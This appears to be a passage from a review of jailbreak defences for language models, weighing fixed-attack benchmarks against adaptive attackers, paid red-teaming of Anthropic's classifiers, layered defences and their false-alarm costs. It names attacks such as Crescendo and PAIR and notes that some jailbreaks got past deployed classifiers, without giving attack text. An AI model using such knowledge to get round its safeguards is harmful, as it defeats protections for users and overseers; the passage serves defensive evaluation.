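The main objection to most of these results is that the researchers tested their defences on a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker who fails can try something else, so a defence that scores well in a paper may still fail in use. AdaShield's results with pictures and with *GAMBIT* are consistent with this, as is the success of Crescendo against circuit breakers. The sparse-autoencoder method also did less against PAIR, closing 15% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with about 28% on the fixed attacks with the same 10-point limit on lost ability.

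A defence can fail against an unfamiliar attack even if nobody has adapted the attack to it. Crescendo was about a year older than Anthropic's first classifiers and wasn't designed with GradSafe in mind, yet its messages scored below those of ordinary users. Testing on attacks left out of training, as Assogba and colleagues did, guards against this problem but doesn't show how the defence would perform against someone who had studied it and set out to defeat it.

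One way to test a defence is to pay people to attack it. Before building its new system, Anthropic's team found two kinds of attack that got past the previous one. People then spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, in about 198,000 attempts. None found a single jailbreak that obtained answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an undefended model. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but a jailbreak that obtained only a few of the answers would not have counted. The attempts are also not a random sample of future attacks, so nobody can calculate the next attacker's chance of success from them. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, had a few jailbreaks that mostly got past Anthropic's deployed classifier.

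A defence can be useful without being unbeatable. If a successful attack takes weeks of work and thousands of messages, fewer people will manage it, and the company has time to notice the attempts and close the account. This works for commercial services but not for open models, because attackers can run those privately and leave out the external filters.

Developers also answer the objection by combining defences. If two defences each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 4%, but if they miss the same attacks, the figure stays at 20%. Two classifiers that read the same prompt are likely to miss the same attacks. A defensive instruction and an output classifier should overlap less, because the classifier can detect a harmful answer even when the framing has led the model to write one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that combining probes of the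 model's activations with an external classifier improved robustness and reduced computation.

Combining filters can increase false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests will together stop up to 2%, and the rate may be far higher for stories or professional questions than for ordinary traffic. Measuring a combined system's value would therefore require testing the whole system both against attackers who can adapt to it and on harmless requests that use the same framings and images as the attackers.
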